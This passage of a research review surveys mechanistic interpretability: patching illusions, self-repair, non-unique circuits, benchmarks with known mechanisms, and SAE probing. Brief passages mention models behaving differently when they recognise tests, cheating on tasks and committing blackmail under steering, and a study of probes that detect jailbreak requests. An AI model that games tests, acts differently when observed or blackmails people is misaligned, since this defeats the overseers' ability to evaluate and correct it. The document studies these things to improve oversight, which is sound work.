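and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and it gets there through h₃. The value h₁ also varies with the input, but nothing later in the network depends on it, so they call it causally disconnected. The value h₂ is dormant: it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. Patching along v replaces only the part of the activation that lies in that direction:

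h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v,

where h′ is the activation on the source input. If the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, then v·h = 3/√2 and v·h′ = 5/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0). The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A researcher would conclude that v stores the input, since patching it makes the network behave as though the input were 5. In fact, the patch took the difference between the inputs from h₁, where it had no effect, and carried it into h₂, where it did.

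Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small. To do the indirect-object task, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in the MLP of layer 8, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. A successful patch should lower the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and a fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

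| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

If the MLP normally passed on the position of the name, replacing its whole activation should have had a large effect, but the logit difference rose only slightly. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, so patching a direction can also succeed because the model normally uses that direction.

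The illusion is probably common, because MLPs have so many disconnected directions. This one turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The illusion may also explain an earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights could replace a fact in a language model even when the layer did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can work by creating a pathway.

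They concede that in the three-value network the label "dormant" depends on the choice of coordinates: after a suitable rotation, v plays the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction is harder to dismiss there. Wu and colleagues also reply, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), that a direction found by alignment search is still useful if it predicts and controls behaviour. This argument supports using the direction for steering, but not the claim that the model stores the information there.

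### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant when other components compensate for its loss, as the Backup Name Movers did in the indirect-object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour in whole layers. After researchers ablated one attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

When later components compensate for an ablated one, two measures of its importance can differ. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the right token's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the component. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2, but later components add 1.5 more than before when it is ablated. Its total effect is then only 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* found the two measures much less correlated than expected.

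*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the difference for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, it used the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, to make sure the head was doing something there. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair even with resampling, so the strange values that zero ablation produces are not the only cause. The repair was incomplete, so ablation still lowered the logit slightly. A researcher who looks for any effect might detect these heads, but one who keeps only the components with the largest effects could discard them.

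The small total effect correctly predicts what would happen if someone removed the head. It is misleading only when a researcher treats it as a measure of what the head does in the intact model.

### Many explanations pass the same test

Redundancy also allows more than one circuit to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer in parallel when the model reasons step by step. Some differences between circuits are trivial, such as one unimportant connection, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reserves "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits perform nearly as well as the full model but share few connections.

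Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check exhaustively to find out how many explanations can pass. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, p and q, is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could compute "p or q" and "p and q", then check that the first is true and the second false. Or it could compute "p but not q" and "q but not p", then check whether either is true. Both algorithms always give the same answers, but they compute different intermediate variables.

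The researchers first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations in each circuit. A single neuron can match more than one gate. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. It matches "or" if every activation above 0.5 counts as true, but "and" if the threshold is 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

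Starting from the algorithm can also produce many explanations that pass the test. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where every interchange intervention gave the predicted output. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. More than one explanation remained even when they kept only the simplest.

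These networks are far smaller than language models and learned very little. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, so models that must use their capacity efficiently may be less ambiguous. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

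### Alignments that do the network's work

The number of possible explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may search for them. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and a model might store some variables in a more complicated form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions and without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

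The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that the network can produce every possible answer from some activation. A sufficiently flexible alignment can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and stores that value in a separate coordinate. After the researcher swaps that coordinate, the alignment maps the result to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

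The theorem proves only that such an alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training non-linear alignments on real networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The alignments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also worked, although less accurately, on trained models too small to have learned the task. The researchers measured accuracy on swaps they had not used in training, so the alignments had not merely memorised the examples. Rotations, by contrast, approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

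In a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, rotations aligned well with the expected algorithm in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network stored its intermediate results. This difference disappeared with more flexible, non-linear alignments, whose accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. But for one algorithm, which copies the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their alignments, so in practice a flexible search can still fail.

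One response is to keep the restriction to linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained on sequences of symbols do store some that way. The restriction excludes only false alignments if large models store everything linearly, but otherwise it excludes some true ones too. No interchange test can settle which is the case, because the result depends on the restriction.

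The restriction also doesn't exclude every false alignment. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a language model that chooses a singular or plural verb and has an extra neuron with no effect on the output. A linear alignment can pick a direction at 45° to both this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. This can make a feature such as the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb is plural. The geometry is the same as in the dormant-pathway illusion, where the part of the direction that differs between inputs is separate from the part that changes the output.

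### Good descriptions of untrained networks

Scores for feature descriptions have a similar weakness, since they can be high even when the network has learned nothing. In the typical procedure used in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a description. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.866 in the language model built for the study, where only a few are active at once, and 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width.

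This score depends on which texts the test includes. *Sparse Transformer* sampled active texts in proportion to activation strength, which favours clear cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on random texts than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. Using equal numbers of active and silent texts also hides false alarms. Suppose a description scores 0.9 by correctly sorting nine out of ten texts of each kind, but the feature is active in only one text in a thousand. Among a thousand ordinary texts, the description would wrongly pick out about a hundred and correctly pick out at most one.

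An accurate description of a feature may describe something trivial. This may be why Heap and colleagues got similar scores for trained and random Pythia models. A random network still gives each word its own consistent starting vector, and later layers preserve some of the differences between words, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. The noise control removed this consistency by giving a word a new random vector each time it appeared. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. Features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

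Random networks do not always match trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which description scores clearly distinguished the two, and a study of chess in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because individual words already correspond to meaningful concepts, whereas a useful idea in chess may not correspond to any simple pattern in the input.

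### What random controls can repair

A random control provides a baseline for a score. If features score 0.85 on a trained model and 0.84 on a random one, the score is not evidence that the model learned them, but 0.85 would be evidence if the random model scored 0.55. The same comparison reveals the problem with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear alignments, which reach 100% accuracy even on an untrained network, so that accuracy must come mostly from the alignment.

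The result depends on what the researcher randomises. Heap and colleagues tried both Pythia's original starting weights and new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. On several standard SAE measures, the network with new random weights resembled the trained model more closely, which made it the stricter control. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE, which tests whether training the SAE, rather than the model, contributes anything.

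Descriptions that do poorly in a comparison with a random network may still be true. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs a simple computation, and that an SAE may describe it correctly. A wrong explanation can also do well. All 85 of Méloux and colleagues' perfect circuits came from a network that had learned XOR, so showing that a random network contains no such circuits would not help to choose among them. The dormant pathway in GPT-2 would probably pass the comparison too, because it relies on later layers that learned to use the position of a name.

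For circuits, the usual control is an equally large random set of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used this control on five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, the researchers identified the components that recurred in the circuits for individual examples. Ablating these components lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets did, so the circuits passed. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Beating the random sets showed that these blocks matter to the model. Researchers would need to compare circuits across tasks to learn whether the blocks explain a particular task.

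## What do tests on models with known mechanisms show?

When several explanations of a model score well, researchers can tell which one is right only if they already know the model's mechanism. They can then run a tool on the model and check its answer connection by connection. Nobody knows the mechanisms of ordinary language models in enough detail for this, so researchers build test models whose mechanisms they know.

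### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to get a model with a known mechanism is to write the mechanism into its weights. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the compiler that produced the "x"-counting transformer in Miller and colleagues' study, does this automatically from a program written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

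The "x"-counting program has two steps. The first writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for any other character, so "xacx" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages these marks over all positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr draws a graph of the steps, works out which values each step can produce, and translates the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head. It then assigns them to layers in the right order and fills in the weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. In this model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the proportions and one holds the marks, so a tool that locates the marks anywhere else is wrong.

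Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network, so a tool could find much of the circuit just by looking for nonzero weights. Trained networks also tend to store several variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues imitated this overlap by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but the components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

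### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead let training choose the weights while forcing the network to follow a known circuit. They take a program compiled by Tracr and match each of its components to one in a larger, untrained transformer. Training then penalises the transformer for three things:

- giving a wrong answer on an ordinary input;
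- giving a different answer from the compiled program after an interchange intervention on matched components;
- changing its answer when the researchers swap the activation of a component outside the circuit.

The researchers added the third penalty to an existing method. It is needed because components outside the supposed circuit can affect the output even when every swap of the matched component gives the right result. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the matched component does so correctly, but two other components add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so swapping the matched component doesn't reveal them. If the input is 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. But if a researcher replaces the first extra component's activation with its value for an input of 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

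InterpBench contains 86 models. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs for small tasks such as counting and sorting, and one implements a simplified indirect-object circuit. To check whether the models were realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on some of the same tasks without prescribing a circuit. In the "x"-counting task, the distribution of the InterpBench model's weights was much closer to the ordinary model's than that of the compiled weights was. The InterpBench models also responded more like ordinary ones when the researchers ablated the components that an automatic search had rejected.

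Even in these models, whether components outside the known circuit affect the output depends on the ablation method. They had almost no effect under resampling or mean ablation, but did under zero ablation. The third penalty allows these components to add a constant to the output, which only zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

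### What tools recover from these models

Gupta and colleagues compared automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. A variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by computing gradients at several points between two inputs. ACDC and EAP-IG performed about equally well, while ordinary EAP did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can remove. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between those two methods.

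When the circuit is known, researchers can also see what kinds of mistakes a method makes. On the same 16 models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors of three methods, including EAP and EAP-IG, and wrongly added connections made up the rest. A faithfulness score doesn't separate these two kinds of error, and Geng and colleagues found that on InterpBench it could rank a worse circuit above the known one.

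In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain what each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits does. For each component, the agent observed its activations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal with an intervention. It later chose one of five labels for the component's role and described the task that the whole circuit performed. The best agent at labeling, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% right, but 72 of the components had the same label, so always choosing that label would have scored 44%. Two language models graded the agents' written descriptions of components from 0 to 1, and no agent averaged more than 0.59.

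An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at identifying the circuits' overall tasks, getting 83% of them right. An agent can therefore often work out what a circuit does while misdescribing how its parts contribute. The stronger agents usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but went wrong when testing it, for example by designing an incomplete test or failing to run the code.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

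The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies common tests to larger models, but very little of it has a known mechanism. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other methods for finding causal variables.

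In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. The benchmark summarises these values in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuits grow, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. If f is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If f is 2 at every size, CPR improves to 2 while CMD worsens to 1. CPR suits a search for components that help the model do the task, and CMD suits a search for everything that affects its performance, including components that make it worse.

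EAP-IG did best on average by both measures. Mueller and colleagues also trained one small model with a known indirect-object circuit, in the manner of InterpBench. For this model they could measure how often a method ranked a true connection above a false one, which should happen half the time by chance. On the indirect-object task, the known circuit and the causal scores gave quite different results:

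| Method | True connection ranked higher (known circuit) | CMD on GPT-2 | CMD on Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

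Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without intervening on them, recovered the known circuit as well as the best method overall, which takes steps between inputs. But on Qwen its CMD was barely better than a random ranking's. Patching every connection individually gave the best CMD on GPT-2, yet on the known circuit it usually ranked true connections below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many connections together. One small model is not enough to establish which column is the better guide, especially since a random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5. But the table gives little reason to assume that a method with a good causal score has found the right connections.

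The causal variable track has no known mechanisms. The researchers propose an algorithm and measure interchange intervention accuracy. For addition, the algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a method has found where the model stores this variable, copying the activation at that location from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer to the first sum from 42 to 32.

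Distributed alignment search generally did best, as expected, since it learns directions specifically for the variable. The comparison between SAE features and plain neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation) is fairer, because the researchers used the same procedure to select from both. SAE features did no better than neurons overall. For the variable that records the position of the right answer in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, neurons averaged 63% across layers and SAE features 51%, compared with 77% for alignment search. On RAVEL, a task that involves changing one attribute of a city (such as its country) without changing others, the gap was only a few points. These results are evidence against using SAEs to locate a variable that a researcher has already specified, but they don't show whether SAEs help researchers discover variables they hadn't thought of.

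Every method did poorly on the carry. Accuracy on Gemma was at chance, and on Llama even alignment search averaged only 54%. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't find. The researchers could have checked which was true in a compiled model, because its mechanism is known.

### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to improve these scores. A method that averaged four ways of scoring connections did best on CPR, while one that discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples did especially well on CMD. None of the circuit entries has a score on the known circuit. In the other track, non-linear methods reached 70% accuracy for a city's country in Llama, compared with 58% for alignment search. Arad and colleagues warn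 that such a method may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

The 2026 results are also causal scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a new way of computing gradients that achieved the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry instead of one global set of directions. Its features beat SAE features by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL and beat neurons in most cases. SAEs' poor results therefore don't extend to every method that learns features without being given the variable.

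In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which method does better depends on the measure. An existing method, MAttr, had a higher CPR than the new one across twelve combinations of model and task, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. The new method did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

### Small models that nobody has explained

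In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with no known mechanisms to check explanations against. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and learned simple tasks through ordinary training. ARC considers a model explained if someone can estimate its performance by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs.

ARC judges such an estimate in two ways. The practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that remain in the explanation, measured in bits. Each yes-or-no fact that the explanation relies on, and that could equally well have gone the other way, adds one bit. Anything still surprising about the network's accuracy adds more. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total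 is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. A perfect version, which ARC built by hand, has two neurons. One ends up holding x₂ − x₁ if that is positive, the other holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive, and the output depends on which neuron is active. The trained network only approximates this. ARC showed that the difference between its two outputs has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, with coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore errs only in a thin sliver of cases:

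error rate ≈ 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The explanation used 14 bits for facts about the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities, or 40 in total. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about the same number.

Checking every region becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC used approximate symmetries to more or less explain a 32-parameter network for three numbers, but it could not explain a 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of the larger network's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far excluding the most recent one. Most of the other neurons had denser connections, and the errors in the approximations grew. A circuit study might have reported these findings as a success, but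 they were not enough to derive the 95.3% accuracy. In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

A method could meet ARC's demanding standard without making a network understandable to people. It could produce an excellent estimate through a long automatic calculation that nobody can follow. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

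### From built-in to learned mechanisms

Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench's small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. This is a sensible presumption, but a tool can also fail because of how researchers made the test models. The InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they matched their circuits perfectly, and this may be why ordinary EAP did poorly on them. On MIB's language models, ordinary EAP scored close to the best methods, at least by CMD, when its ablations used activations from other inputs.

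Success on these models is harder to generalise. Each InterpBench model performs one task, while the components of a language model take part in many. The training penalties also rule out backup components like those in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, because a component that compensated for a swapped activation would make the model's output differ from the program's. The models also have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs, so Gupta and colleagues didn't attempt one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes more generally that results on synthetic models may not transfer to ordinary ones. Large models with planted behaviours are more realistic, but researchers know only what they trained these models to do, not how the models do it. Passing a test with a built-in mechanism is therefore closer to a minimum requirement for a tool than to proof that it works on learned mechanisms.

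AlgZoo provides some direct evidence that learned mechanisms are less tidy than handmade ones. For the ten-number task, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy using ten maximums, each of which leaves out a different number. The trained network has a few similar neurons, but ARC could not match most of its neurons to those in the handmade network. A tool could therefore recover the handmade mechanism perfectly and still fail to explain the trained network.

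## Why judge tools by results on practical tasks?

Researchers can test whether a tool helps them do something better even when nobody knows the model's true mechanism. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made this test its main standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and began to choose projects for their practical value to AI safety.

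### Goals, proxy tasks and baselines

Under this approach, a project usually starts with a goal for future AI systems, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. Those systems don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task they can measure on current models. For instance, they could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to suppress this effect. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

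The team credits Sam Marks, among others, with a very similar idea, that researchers should validate their findings on "downstream" tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, describe these as tasks that one can define without mentioning interpretability. Detecting harmful requests is one such task, but finding the circuit that detects them is not, because judging the result would again require knowing the true mechanism. An illusory finding should fail when someone tries to use it, so practical success is evidence that a finding is real. It isn't proof, because unfaithful explanations can also help people, as Jacovi and Goldberg's system of random highlights shows. Google DeepMind adds the North Star because a real finding can still be unimportant.

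A success counts in a tool's favour only if simpler methods do worse. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature labelled "long explanations" and makes a model's answers shorter by suppressing it. The result supports the label, but if asking the model to be brief works just as well, there is no reason to train an SAE just to get short answers.

The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing something new only after they have failed. The simple methods include prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Another is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Every complication adds settings to tune and places for bugs, and experiments on the largest models are already slow.

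Nanda's team used to believe that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous than methods that observe only its inputs and outputs. They now think both kinds can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to refute hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence. Failures of causal tests support this view. Makelov and colleagues intervened directly on GPT-2's activations and got a convincing result from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Internal evidence is still useful, because a model can recognise a test without leaving any sign of it in the transcript.

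Proxy tasks can also test understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. For this kind of test, the prediction has to be non-trivial and come true, and it matters less whether another method could have produced the same effect. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour. Evidence that a vector built from prompts about testing makes a model commit blackmail more often would impress them more than evidence that an SAE feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent testing.

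The team gives two main reasons for changing course when it did. Current models show behaviours worth studying, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, which earlier models hardly showed. Reverse-engineering had also progressed less than the team had hoped, partly because self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. The team thinks this research should continue, but that people should judge it by what it makes possible. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic produced one of Google DeepMind's main examples of practical work, prefers to explore freely rather than start with a proxy task, and finds objective tasks useful mostly as a check at the end.

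### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

The team bases much of its case on its own experience with SAEs. During 2024 it measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations and how few features it needed for each one. New designs improved the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error would be good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published its new approach, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

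An SAE can improve on both numbers and become less useful, as in this invented example. A model processes three kinds of object equally often. Its activation has two parts, h₁ for red and h₂ for square.

| Object | Activation | Active features in SAE A | Active features in SAE B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0) | red | red circle |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | square | blue square |
| Red square | (1, 1) | red, square | red square |

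Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. B scores better on sparsity because it always uses one feature, while A uses 4/3 on average. But only A can detect red objects with a single feature. B's "red circle" feature misses every red square, which is half of the red objects.

Synthetic data also lets researchers count the features an SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on data they had generated from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

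### Can SAE features make better probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how useful SAEs are for training probes, which people already do with activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Ordinary probes used Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, and SAE probes used the SAE's features for the same activation. The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

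To build an SAE probe, they first calculated

dᵢ = |average of feature i on "yes" examples − average of feature i on "no" examples|

for every feature. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a simple classifier on those. If each feature represents one concept, such a probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns in them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor.

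Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods, trains a probe with each, chooses the one that does best on a validation set, and then measures its performance on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two results is what SAEs contribute. Reporting the best SAE probe on the test data would have been misleading, because among many SAEs one will probably beat the baseline by luck, and a practitioner couldn't know in advance which.

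They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Performance can fall because the method that scores best on the validation set may have done so by chance.

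SAE probes had no meaningful advantage when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, and varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes didn't produce a meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the practitioner sometimes chose them for as many as 40 datasets. The researchers also randomly changed up to half of the training labels. This corrupts the validation set too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no advantage.

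The researchers tested the probes on eight tasks under distribution shift, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. To find out why, the researchers used the features' labels on three of these tasks. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a language model ranked the probe's eight features by relevance, with "mentions of living rooms" at the top and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" at the bottom. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, but the third task seemed to need all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore explain only some of the poor results.

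*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. They also report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong baseline.

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to a safety application. In results published in March 2025, they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusal. They trained the probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. They also included requests that only looked harmful. In training, such a request might ask how many words a dangerous instruction contained, and in the test it might ask the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

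A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One cause is that the SAE loses relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar requests would barely have shown the loss.

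The SAE did help the team prepare the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this difference and others like it. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new requests, so the final comparison understates what the SAE contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

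Smith and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to decide how much these results should count against SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE could do worse than a linear probe that combines many. The SAE may also have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental patterns just as clearly. The experiment shows which method to use for this task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the SAE's features are the ones the model uses.

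### Known concepts and unexpected ones

SAEs also did badly on other tasks where the researcher already knew which concept to look for. For steering, AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. For unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, Farrell and colleagues found that holding the relevant SAE features at fixed values was less effective than other methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. This experiment later became part of SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Smith and colleagues give it as an example of a useful failure, since researchers can try to build SAEs that do better on the same task.

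SAEs do sometimes beat the baselines. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled examples were scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider most of these successes somewhat niche or contrived. Google DeepMind also mentions a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, although they did worse when all the text was in English.

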